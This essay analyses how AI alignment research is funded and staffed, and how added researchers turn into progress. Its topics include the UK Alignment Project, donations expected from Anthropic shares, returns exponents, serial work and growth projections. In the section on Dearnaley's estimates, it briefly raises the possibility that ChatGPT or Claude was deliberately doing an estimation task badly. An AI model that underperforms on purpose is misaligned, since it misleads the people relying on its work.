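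So alignment funding has grown along with AI safety funding as a whole, perhaps faster. But nobody has published yearly figures for alignment alone, so anyone who projects alignment research using the growth rate of all AI safety funding is making an assumption they can't check against the data.

### Governments and companies

The largest public fund devoted to alignment by name is the UK's Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million in July 2025. By February 2026 it had reached £27 million and awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages £450,000 a project, and the Alignment Project sets a limit of £1 million.

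Some of the £27 million comes from outside government. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth. The other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Manifund's table already includes the last two, so adding the full £27 million to its total would count some donations twice.

The US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly fund university work on understanding and controlling AI systems, with awards of about $1.5 million for one year. Manifund's table leaves out this programme and Nvidia's promise of computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia's support would average $50 million a year, in processor time rather than salaries.

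The biggest gap in the data is how much AI companies spend on their own alignment research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit, but gives no amount. Zaremba writes that AI companies put "substantial resources" into model safety, but also gives no figure.

Staff counts allow a rough guess at what AI companies spend. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had between 85 and perhaps 170 technical safety staff in 2025. If each cost an illustrative $1 million a year in pay and computing, the three companies spent between $85 million and $170 million. That is substantial next to the $566 million from donors that year, especially because nearly all of the companies' spending went to technical work. The real cost per person could be several times higher,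 because these companies pay partly in shares and own far more computing than any nonprofit can rent.

### The expected wave of donations

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 18 November 2026, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, went through the charitable promises attached to those shares. The values below use the closing price on 23 November, $87.64, and convert estimates made at other prices:

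| Source of donations | Approximate value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees, with the company's matching shares | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven co-founders' pledges of 80 per cent of their shares | $118 billion | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Any of these sums is dozens of times larger than all AI safety funding in 2026, but it is unclear how much will reach alignment research.

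The Public Benefit Fund looks like the least promising source. Anthropic set it up for things the company doesn't already do, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Since the company does its safety research in-house, it has no obvious reason to pay for more through the fund. Its recent gifts outside the fund also seem to be for other purposes: $200 million for research on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco.

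Employees seem more likely to give to AI safety. About half take part in the company's donation programme, which adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. But many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and many will probably use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on.

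The founders' pledges are the least certain. Anthropic's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

Philanthropy experts disagree about how fast such money moves. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks the sense of danger around AI should make these donors act more urgently than earlier ones. But he also finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Adam Nash expects younger donors to give sooner, though he has a business interest in their doing so because he runs a company that manages donor-advised funds. The philosopher Peter Singer hopes the money will go toward fighting extreme poverty, and animal charities want a share too.

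Alexander Berger estimated in an interview (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) that new donors from Anthropic and OpenAI might give around $40 billion a year across all causes if they spent 10 per cent of their assets annually. He said he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient Giving itself might become. All expected AI safety funding in 2026 equals less than 5 per cent of that $40 billion. If the new donors gave 1 per cent of the $40 billion to AI safety, they would add $400 million a year, which would be useful but smaller than Coefficient Giving's own increase in 2026. If they gave 10 per cent, they would add $4 billion a year and more than triple the field's income.

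Public information doesn't narrow that range much. The lower end seems the safer assumption for 2027, because most of the shares can't move before the spring and recipients will then need time to hire. Someone who expects transformative AI by the end of that year should count on very little of this money.

The amount donated also depends on how well AI is doing. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later, in November. The Public Benefit Fund magnifies such movements, because the board may add another 2 per cent of the company to it each time the company's value rises by half above the starting price. At $124.50 a share, 42 per cent above the November close, the fund could be worth about $148 billion, twice its value at that close. A share price that high would probably mean that AI was advancing quickly, so donations would tend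 to grow as transformative AI came closer and shrink if progress stalled, even if donors ignored forecasts.

### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 per cent of Manifund's total for 2025 and 54 per cent of the total expected for 2026. Most of the fall comes from the 2026 figures for the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Astralis and Macroscopic, which are the least certain in the table, so it is weak evidence of diversification. With the more cautious figures used earlier, the 2026 share is 65 per cent.

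Counting organisations also makes the field look less concentrated than it is. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. He promised about $5 million to the first round of a newer fund, Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn is another large donor there. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, although Resolution hopes to find others. Astralis is more independent than most, because it pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees.

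This concentration makes it risky to extrapolate from past funding growth. The funding totals for 2025 and 2026 mostly reflect what one couple and their advisers decided, and a new decision could double annual funding again or halve it within a year. Headcount tends to change gradually because it results from hundreds of separate decisions.

The field has already lost one major donor. In February 2022, people at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, which made AI safety one of its main causes. Within months it had committed more than $100 million across all its causes. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and the bankruptcy estate later tried to recover money from some of the recipients. People who had left their jobs to start new projects had to compete for a much smaller pool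 of funding.

The collapse doesn't seem to have stopped the field from growing. Technical staff roughly doubled between the counts of 2022 and 2025, although two counts three years apart could easily miss a bad year in between. Donations from Anthropic's shares are also more likely to shrink than to vanish because, unlike FTX's money, the shares are stock in a large listed company. But in 2022 the field's largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, was still there to support some of the projects that had lost their funding. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, the other funders in Manifund's table would have to more than double their giving to replace it.

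## How added effort turns into progress

Adding up researcher-years treats them as interchangeable. In the earlier ten-year sketch, the level path of 100 people, the growing path and the late surge from ten people to 910 all came to 1,000 researcher-years. Fields that followed these three paths probably wouldn't make equal progress, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's research, some steps can't start until others finish, and newcomers need training.

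### The returns exponent

The simplest way to allow for crowding is to raise the effort rate to a power:

progress per year = (effort rate)^λ

The returns exponent is λ (lambda). When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the year's progress, and when it is below 1, progress less than doubles. The exponent is also the ratio of what one more researcher adds to what the average researcher contributes. At 0.5, the next researcher adds half as much as the average one.

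The last two columns below compare the three ten-year paths by adding up each year's progress.

| Returns exponent | Progress from ten times the effort | Growing path, as a share of the level path | Late surge, as a share of the level path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 91% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 88% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 89% | 65% |

Steady growth loses only about a tenth to crowding at each of the lower exponents, while the surge loses between 32 and 41 per cent. The surge loses slightly less at 0.3 than at 0.5 because staff numbers matter less at lower exponents. At 0.3, the ten people of the early years achieve half of what a hundred would, compared with a third at 0.5.

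### Estimates of the exponent

The exponent comes from growth economics. Many models from the early 1990s implied that more researchers would make an economy grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of industrialised countries didn't fit this, and proposed a modified model with a parameter, λ, that allows for duplicated research. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this effect "stepping on toes". For example, two researchers might discover the same improvement in inkjet printing without knowing of each other, or companies might knowingly race for the same patent.

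Jones and Williams worked out a rough lower bound for λ. They assumed that an extra dollar of research returns at least 30 per cent a year and that industry spends at least 2.2 per cent of output on research. Productivity grew by 1.25 per cent a year. Then

λ ≥ 0.30 × 0.022 / 0.0125 ≈ 0.5

The numerator is the growth that research would cause if every dollar earned as much as the last one, and the denominator is the actual growth. A lower estimate, about 0.2, was distrusted because it relied on patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century.

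Later work hasn't settled the matter. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled the published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. The estimates tended to be higher when studies measured research by labour, as a count of researcher-years does. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) used 1 as their main assumption and 0.75 as a check, and wrote that there was no consensus on the right value. They chose 1 because they measured research by spending divided by wages, so a less talented recruit on a lower salary already counted for less. That reason doesn't apply to headcounts.

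Tom Davidson, who models how fast AI could speed up its own development, uses an exponent of about 0.4 for AI research but says there is little evidence to determine it. One reply pointed out that at 0.4, 1,000 engineers would achieve only as much as one engineer working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe of a company like OpenAI. The same exponent looks more sensible for smaller changes, since it implies that going from 100 engineers to 1,000 is like making the original 100 work 2.5 times as fast. The objector guessed about 0.55 for changes of that kind.

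None of these figures comes from alignment research. Alignment researchers don't race for patents and many publish their results, which removes some causes of duplication and makes the lowest values less plausible. For gradual growth, anything between about 0.4 and 0.75 seems defensible, although Cook and Corlouer used 0.3 for research spending in their model. The figure should be lower for a surge, because Bloom and colleagues expected duplication and shortages of talent to be worse when research doubles within a year than when it doubles slowly. Using a single exponent for all three paths, as the table does, therefore overstates the progress a surge would produce relative to the other paths.

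A constant exponent also puts no limit on how much adding people can speed up research. Even at 0.3, enough people could in theory finish any amount of research in an afternoon. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell proposes that useful effort is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current tools can divide up and recombine. Trammell thinks the number of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, and is mainly concerned with AI systems, whose numbers could grow far faster than any human profession. But a field that goes from ten people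 to 910 in a year might also have more effort available than its tools can divide up and recombine.

### Harder ideas are a separate problem

Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, though density kept doubling about every two years. Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s while productivity growth stayed level or fell.

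Crowding, the effect of many people researching at once, could explain part of this. With a returns exponent of 0.5, 18 times as many researchers would make only 4.2 times as much progress, so chip research need only have become 4.2 times harder. The rest depends on how much people have already discovered.

Rising difficulty doesn't change which of the three fields gets furthest. If each step in alignment is harder than the one before, all three still face the same steps in the same order, so the field that would have gone furthest if the steps were easy still does. Rising difficulty does increase the total effort required, but under the rule for problems of unknown difficulty, each doubling of cumulative effort already has the same value. A projection that also made ideas harder to find would therefore risk counting the same difficulty twice.

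### Work that has to happen in order

Extra people become less useful as a field gets crowded, and they can be no use at all when the work is serial. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates the problem of serial work with invented numbers in *A note about differential technological development*. In his example, alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 split into pieces that one person can finish in five years, and people can work on all of those pieces at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available.

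Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Adding more people wouldn't make this faster, because the long pieces take 25 years no matter how many people are available. Two hundred people working for five years would also put in 1,000 researcher-years, but the long pieces would still need another 20 years. The problem would count as solved in both cases in a projection based on cumulative effort.

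This limit is a case of Amdahl's law from computer science, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to people working with AI. If a tenth of a job has to be done one step at a time, no number of workers can do the whole job more than ten times as fast as one worker.

Soares was arguing against research that improves alignment but also brings AGI closer. If AGI were 26 years away in this example, losing two of those years would be fatal even if the research completed all 900 researcher-years of divisible work. The argument applies outside the example only to the extent that alignment work is serial. Soares thinks that studying the behaviour of current systems is easy to divide, because many people can make observations at the same time, but that theory is hard to divide, because it depends on finding the right concepts. In mathematics and physics, that has sometimes taken a new generation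 who grew up with the old concepts and could see past them.

A commenter objected that all the examples came from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial, whereas engineering work can be split among people well enough for wartime governments to speed it up. A defender of Soares's view replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers could help once somebody does.

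Another commenter accepted the model for people who need a complete theory of alignment, but not for those who would settle for a "craft" that works on AI of roughly human ability. Such AI could then help align its successors. Nguyen and Barnett have a similar dispute with their critics over who counts as an alignment researcher. People who trust only methods that would work at any level of capability tend to expect a long chain of theoretical steps, while those who expect today's techniques to carry over to more capable AI can be more hopeful that adding researchers will help. McAleese counted only 12 theorists in 2025, so most of the field appears to be doing work that is easier to divide among people, which is reassuring only if the problem needs that kind of work.

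Capabilities research also has serial steps, but alignment research may have more. In a forum thread, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, the questioner attributes the view that safety research is harder to parallelize to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute. One answer points to an interview in which Christiano appears to reject that view. If Yudkowsky is right, alignment would fall further behind each year even if both fields' staff grew by the same percentage.

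### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

Soares has also argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Researchers stack, in this sense, if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most people can't make much progress on alignment unless they have an intuition about where a solution might lie, and people with a promising intuition are rare.
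2. There are so many possible directions that each new person with such an intuition tends to start a new one. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's research programmes, for instance, don't speed each other up.
3. Assistants and the occasional like-minded colleague can make one of these leaders perhaps twice as fast.
4. New leaders therefore add new paths without doing much to shorten the existing ones.

In the extreme case, every path would succeed after 30 years of study, so the solution would arrive 30 years after the first person started, however many people followed. Soares calls this a crude toy model and accepts that real paths differ in length, so more people should help at least a little. Soares also reports trying several ways to get research leaders to work in the same direction, all of which failed.

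One critic thought that stacking was the wrong standard. If a thousand people can build a nuclear power station, nobody expects a million people to build it a thousand times faster. Good researchers also shouldn't expect to be good at coordinating other researchers, which is a separate skill that people spend careers learning. This is a fair criticism of the idea that alignment is unusual, and it makes Soares's failed attempts weaker evidence. But it doesn't justify a projection that gives every researcher-year the same value, because the critic agrees that large projects don't scale in proportion.

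The premise about intuitions is more doubtful. It describes people who start research programmes, and the evidence for it comes from a handful of well-known theorists. An engineer who tests whether a training method makes models more honest can build on someone else's idea, and ten engineers can test ten versions of it. Soares would probably answer that this work is incremental and unlikely to decide the outcome, but that answer depends on the disagreement about what kind of work alignment requires.

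### Many bets at once

Even if adding researchers to a research path doesn't get it finished sooner, having more researchers may help because they can try more paths. Soares's toy case assumes that every path is equally long. If some are much shorter than others and nobody knows which, trying more of them makes the first success come sooner.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes a worked example by Richard Nelson in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each design has a 40 per cent chance of being good, and building and testing a prototype takes 20 months and reveals whether it is. A good design takes another 20 months to finish and a poor one another 50. With one prototype, the expected time is 58 months. With two in parallel, it falls to 50.8 months, and the expected cost falls from $90 million to $88 million. Both fall because the second prototype often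 saves the air force from finishing a poor design.

Further prototypes help less. Five would bring the expected time down to about 42 months, and no number could bring it below 40, since even a good design needs 20 months of testing and 20 of development. Trying several approaches in parallel reduces the risk of relying on a slow one, but it doesn't speed up the fastest.

The same pattern appears if each approach to alignment has, say, an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding before the deadline. Ten approaches give a 40 per cent chance that at least one works, twenty give 64 per cent, and thirty give 79 per cent. The returns would diminish more slowly if a few approaches were far better than the rest. One of Soares's commenters simulated such a case and found that the best result improved roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but agreed that each attempt might still need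 a minimum amount of time.

The weak assumption here is that approaches fail independently. Alignment researchers read the same papers and study similar models, so a mistaken belief about how AI will develop could cause many approaches to fail together. Soares raises the worse possibility that workable approaches will become visible only after the early ones have failed.

Scherer calculated how to spread projects over six periods, stopping at the first success, when each project has a 5 per cent chance and the target is 95 per cent overall. The schedule that needed the fewest projects on average was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, which takes about 23. Running ten projects in every period would take about 24. Running all 60 in the last period gives the same chance of success but always takes 60 projects.

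Few funders would mind that waste if the alternative were failing to solve alignment. The bigger problem with waiting is that 60 simultaneous projects can't learn from one another's failures. Scherer found that running projects in sequence becomes more attractive when finished projects improve the odds for later ones. This counts against a late surge in effort, unless the early projects would have studied systems too unlike transformative AI for the results to be much use.

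### Training and supervision

Newcomers may also slow a field down before they speed it up. In a 1975 book, the computer scientist Fred Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now known as Brooks's law. The new people have to learn the project, and those who know it have to stop and teach them. Communication also takes more time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* describes this overhead as growing with the square of the team's size, because the number of pairs of people grows that way. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 910 people form more than 400,000.

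A research field can avoid most of the communication by splitting into groups that seldom talk, but this risks more duplicated work. Training is harder to avoid. Suppose 100 experienced researchers have two years before transformative AI arrives, and 100 newcomers join them at the start. The newcomers produce nothing useful in their first year, and each takes up a fifth of an experienced researcher's time.

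| | Useful researcher-years in year 1 | Useful researcher-years in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Newcomers useful at once | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Newcomers with a one-year lag | 80 | 200 | 280 |

The newcomers work for a total of 200 researcher-years but add only 80 to the field's useful work. If transformative AI arrived after one year instead of two, hiring them would have reduced the useful work from 100 researcher-years to 80. Over ten years, the same lag would reduce the total by only 6 per cent, so it matters mainly for people who expect transformative AI soon or a late surge in hiring.

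Supervision also limits how fast a field can absorb people. If each newcomer needs a fifth of an experienced researcher's time, ten experienced researchers working full-time as supervisors could take on 50 newcomers, far short of the 900 who join in the surge. Growth of 25 to 30 per cent a year, about the recent rate for technical staff, would take only 5 or 6 per cent of experienced researchers' time.

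The one-year lag and the fifth of a supervisor's time are illustrative, and the real figures depend on who joins. An engineer with years of experience training large models at an AI company might be useful within weeks, while a graduate from another subject could need more than a year. Training may also take longer as a field matures. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Ben Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and working in larger teams, apparently because they had more to learn before they could add anything new. Copies of an AI system could skip most of this training, since each starts out knowing what the original knew.

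## Continued exponential growth

The simplest projection assumes that the effort rate keeps growing by the same percentage every year. If it has always grown at that rate, today's headcount and the growth rate are enough to calculate how much research the field has already done.

Let e₀ be the present effort rate and g the continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of one plus the yearly growth. Growth of 21 per cent a year gives g = ln(1.21) = 0.19. The effort rate at time t is e₀ exp(gt), with negative t for the past. Adding up all past effort gives

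C₀ = ∫ e₀ exp(gt) dt, from t = −∞ to 0, = e₀ / g

and continuing the sum to a date T years ahead gives

C(T) = (e₀ / g) exp(gT)

Over T years the headcount and the total both grow by a factor of exp(gT), so both have the same doubling time, which is 3.6 years at 21 per cent annual growth.

McAleese's 2025 count was about 600 technical staff, and 600 / 0.19 is about 3,150 researcher-years so far. In five years the total would grow 2.6-fold, which means adding about 5,000 researcher-years, more than in the field's whole history. Faster growth changes both parts of the sum:

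| Growth per year, past and future | Researcher-years so far | Added in the next five years | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 3,150 | 5,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 27% | 2,500 | 5,800 | 3.3-fold |
| 39% | 1,800 | 7,600 | 5.2-fold |

The past total is smaller in the lower rows because a field that has grown quickly to 600 people had very few until recently. The 3,150 is close to the 3,300 estimated from founding dates, but this is a weak check because McAleese fitted the 21 per cent curve to the same data.

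An error in the headcount doesn't affect the last column. If the true number of researchers were 1,200, the past and future totals would both double, and the total would still grow 2.6-fold. This helps because the growth rate seems to depend less than the headcount on how strictly one counts.

Under the rule for problems of unknown difficulty, every doubling of cumulative effort has the same value, so if effort doubles at regular intervals, each year adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of a solution. If the problem takes between 1,000 and a million researcher-years, as in the earlier illustration, and is still unsolved after 3,150, annual growth of 21 per cent adds about 3.3 points a year.

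### From 10 per cent done to 25

Roger Dearnaley made a projection of this kind in the essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (February 2026). Dearnaley guessed that the field was about 10 per cent of the way to a solution, or perhaps 20 per cent excluding the painstaking, less conceptual work that AI systems might soon be able to help with. Dearnaley took a growth rate of roughly 20 per cent a year from McAleese and hoped for at least five years before AGI.

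Five years of growth at 20 per cent a year multiplies the total by about 2.5. The field would go from 10 per cent done to 25 per cent, or from 20 to 50 per cent with a lot of help from AI. Dearnaley considered neither result good enough, and didn't want imperfectly aligned AI to finish the work unsupervised.

The essay therefore proposes raising the field's growth to 50 per cent a year. At that rate, headcount would rise 7.6-fold in five years, but cumulative work would rise only fourfold. This would take the field from 10 per cent done to 40 per cent, or from 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

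The total amount of work done grows more slowly than the headcount because the two grow together only if the growth rate has always been the same. After a long period of 20 per cent annual growth, past work equals about 5.5 years of work at today's rate. Five years of 50 per cent growth would add another 16.3 years' worth, bringing the total to 21.7, about four times the starting amount. If the field had always grown by 50 per cent a year, past work would equal only 2.5 years of work at today's rate, and the total would grow 7.6-fold, like the headcount.

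Extending the calculation to other dates shows when the faster growth would pay off. Both columns start from 10 per cent done:

| Years from now | Share done with 20% growth | Share done with 50% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 16% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% |
| 7.5 | 39% | 100% |
| 12.6 | 100% | – |

Faster growth would bring the finish forward by about five years, but would make almost no difference to someone who expects transformative AI within two years.

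### The guesses behind the projection

Dearnaley calls the 10 and 20 per cent figures a gut feeling. They came partly from comparing alignment with older problems on a difficulty scale that Chris Olah of Anthropic drew up. The scale runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in computer science to "impossible".

For this comparison, Claude estimated that steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work over two centuries, and that rocketry took 3.3 to 3.7 million up to the end of Apollo. Several estimates by Claude and ChatGPT for AI safety ranged from about 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, after Dearnaley added some work on how language models learn. These estimates relied heavily on McAleese's data but scaled it up by different amounts to account for people outside McAleese's criteria.

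ChatGPT's highest estimates were about twice Claude's. Dearnaley found no clear reason for the gap and considered whether one of the models was deliberately doing the task badly.

The formula C₀ = e₀ / g gives a rough check on this range. At 20 per cent growth, a past total of 27,000 person-years would require about 4,900 full-time people today, 3,600 would require about 650, and the range's geometric mean, about 10,000, would require 1,800. *Startup studio*, a post from the training organisation BlueDot, gives a similar figure of about 2,000, but for AI safety as a whole. In October 2026 BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, put the number of people with a full-time job helping AI turn out well, a broader group still, at 2,000 to 3,000. Both figures are well below 4,900, so the top of the range looks too high.

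The projection multiplies the share of the work already done by a growth factor, so it doesn't depend on the past total. The total matters only for judging whether 10 per cent is plausible. If 10,000 person-years were a tenth of the work, alignment would take 100,000, several times as much as steam-engine safety and far less than the Apollo programme.

The growth rate has better support, though 20 per cent a year is probably a little low. A rate of 25 to 30 per cent best fits the 2022 and 2025 counts, and would take the field from 10 per cent done to between 31 and 37 per cent in five years.

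A larger problem is that "10 per cent done" describes progress, while the 2.5-fold increase is in effort. Multiplying one by the other assumes a returns exponent of 1. Lower exponents give much less encouraging results after five years:

| Returns exponent | Share done with 20% growth | Share done with 50% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 18% |

With an exponent of 0.5, 20 per cent more researchers make only about 10 per cent more progress. The small field of earlier years also accounts for more of the progress so far, so newcomers add proportionally less to the total. Under these assumptions, more than doubling the growth rate gains only two percentage points in five years, even though staff increases 7.6-fold.

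Dearnaley's account of the field suggests that returns aren't that low. Dearnaley saw real progress mostly in the previous two or three years, and especially in the last one. With 20 per cent growth, only 24 per cent of all progress would fall in the last three years if the exponent were 0.5, and 42 per cent if it were 1. However, this is one person's impression, and better models to study could have produced the same burst of progress without a larger workforce.

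### Applications and places

The number of people who want to enter the field is growing faster than the field. MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, has the best records. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, said in a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that applications were growing by 40 to 70 per cent a year, compared with about 25 per cent for the field.

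Newer figures appear in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an analysis from 2026. Summer cohorts attract more applicants than winter ones, so the last column compares each cohort with the one a year before:

| Cohort | Completed applications | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 23% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 48% |
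| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 52% |

From summer 2024 to summer 2026, applications grew by an average of 37 per cent a year. Starting from Dearnaley's figure of 460 for summer 2023 raises the average to 69 per cent, so Kidd's range depends a good deal on the starting year. The additional applicants don't seem to have been less qualified, at least at first, since the share with doctorates rose from 20 per cent in summer 2024 to 28 per cent in winter 2025–26. The education figures for summer 2026 add up to only about 75 per cent, so they can't be compared with the earlier ones.

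Other programmes have grown faster still, from smaller or less selective beginnings:

- MARS, another mentorship programme, had 319 applications for January 2025, 468 for July and 658 for December, according to its organisers' figures in Dearnaley's essay. That is a rise of 106 per cent in eleven months.
- SPAR, which also matches newcomers with mentors, received 6,000 applications in one round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, according to Kairos, the organisation that runs it.
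- BlueDot's applications were growing by about 370 per cent a year, according to Kidd, who credited its advertising and added that this "can't go on".

Kidd is right about BlueDot, since five years at that rate would multiply its applications more than 2,000-fold. Growth in the number of people BlueDot teaches already looks slower. BlueDot's *About us* lists 400 participants for 2022, 900 for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and over 10,000 by 2026. If these are all running totals, the total grew by roughly 70 per cent a year from 2024 to 2026. If the earlier figures are yearly and only the last is a total, BlueDot taught fewer people a year after 2024 than in 2024. The courses also cover governance and biosecurity, so many of these people will never do alignment research.

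Applications also exaggerate interest, because one person can apply to several programmes. The number of places is a better guide to how many researchers will join, and it has grown more slowly. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 and 100. The number of fellows rose by 22 per cent, about as fast as the field, while applications rose by 52 per cent. MATS made offers to 126 of 2,203 unique applicants, or 5.7 per cent, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

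Yearly intake should rise faster than summer intake, because Kidd planned three cohorts for 2026 instead of two. Three cohorts of 120 would make 360 fellows a year. Kidd said that 80 per cent of the 446 people who had completed the fellowship had gone on to permanent work in AI safety, including some on independent grants. At that rate, about 290 of the 360 fellows would go on to permanent work in the field.

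A field of 600 that grows by 21 per cent a year must add 126 people in the first year and about 270 in the fifth. MATS alone could come close to supplying them, although some of its fellows work on policy and others would have joined the field anyway. Growth of 50 per cent would mean adding 300 people in the first year and about 1,500 in the fifth, so the training programmes would have to expand as quickly as the field.

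People may also be starting useful work sooner. Kairos now thinks that its most promising participants start having an impact within about five to nine months, mainly because they feel more urgency to move into direct work. Growth driven by this urgency might weaken if transformative AI came to seem further away.

### New employers

Trained researchers need jobs, and new organisations are providing some of them. Of the organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, fifteen started in 2024 and five in 2025, including LawZero, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a team at Meta. These twenty employed 107 of the 604 technical staff. Resolution and Tsimerman's institute have since received large grants, and in April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers, to run from September 2026 to February 2027.

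Some teams are expanding much faster than the field. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, and that FAR.AI and MATS were doubling. If all 40 Anthropic staff on McAleese's list were in a group that tripled, Anthropic would add 80 people in a year. Doubling FAR.AI's 15 and MATS's 20 would add 35 more. These 115 people would enlarge the field by 19 per cent if none of them came from other safety organisations.

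These are among the field's most successful employers, so their growth rates are poor evidence of the average. But they show that growth above 25 per cent is possible for a year or two without any new kind of institution. Dearnaley notes that some technology start-ups increase their staff by 50 or even 100 per cent a year for several years, with some inefficiency, and thinks experienced people could also move from universities and capabilities teams. Dearnaley identifies funding as the main limit, whereas the hiring managers Kidd consults say they have money but can't find enough people who meet their standards.

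BlueDot is much more ambitious than Dearnaley. It wants the AI safety workforce to grow from about 2,000 to 100,000 by 2030, which would mean more than doubling every year. At 21 per cent a year, the same increase would take about 20 years.

### How far past growth can be trusted

There are only two proper counts of technical staff, roughly 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, and a straight line fits them as well as an exponential curve does. The field will have 1,100 people in 2030 if it keeps adding 100 a year, or about 1,900 if it keeps doubling every three years.

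The difference in cumulative work is smaller at first. From 2025 to 2030, the straight line would add about 4,250 researcher-years and the exponential curve 5,650. By 2035, they would have added 11,000 and nearly 24,000. The choice between the two therefore matters much more to people who expect transformative AI to arrive late, and these people also have to extrapolate furthest beyond the data.

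McAleese's fitted curve uses more points, one for each year since 2010, but all of them are reconstructed from the 2025 staff figures. The total can therefore fall only when an organisation closes, so the curve will nearly always rise, whether or not the field grew steadily.

The growth rate is also sensitive to the small starting count. The list implies 50 technical staff in 2010, but that includes the 30 people now on Google DeepMind's team, who were almost certainly not there yet. Growth from 50 to 604 averages 18 per cent a year. Removing the 30 from the 2010 count raises the average to 26 per cent. This assumption about one company changes the rate by about as much as the gap between a cautious forecast and an optimistic one.

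A small base also makes high growth rates easy to reach. The 50 technical staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, which a single government decision created, would add 13 per cent to the 386 people in McAleese's reconstruction for 2022. Adding 13 per cent to a field of 1,900 would take an institute of about 250 people.

New organisations may be adding fewer staff than before. On McAleese's list, active organisations founded in 2022 had 117 technical staff in 2025, compared with 136 for those founded in 2023 and 83 for those founded in 2024. One reader thought the latest points made the curve look S-shaped. McAleese replied that 2025 was not over, so some of that year's organisations were still missing. This doesn't explain the drop for 2024, but organisations founded that year had also had less time to hire and to become known. Even if the drop reflects a real decline, the large grants and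 new institutes of 2026 make a slowdown before 2027 unlikely.

It is also unclear whether the causes of past growth will continue. Kidd thinks that the field grew because more people encountered capable AI, and that safety research "really kicked into gear" after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Nearly all the time between the two counts falls after that release, so their growth rate may partly reflect the response to one event. More impressive AI systems could keep drawing people in, and the applications for 2026 suggest that they are doing so. But the growth rate would then depend on how fast AI advances, so a projection that assumes steady 25 per cent growth regardless of when transformative AI arrives will probably underestimate research effort if it arrives early and overestimate it if it arrives late.

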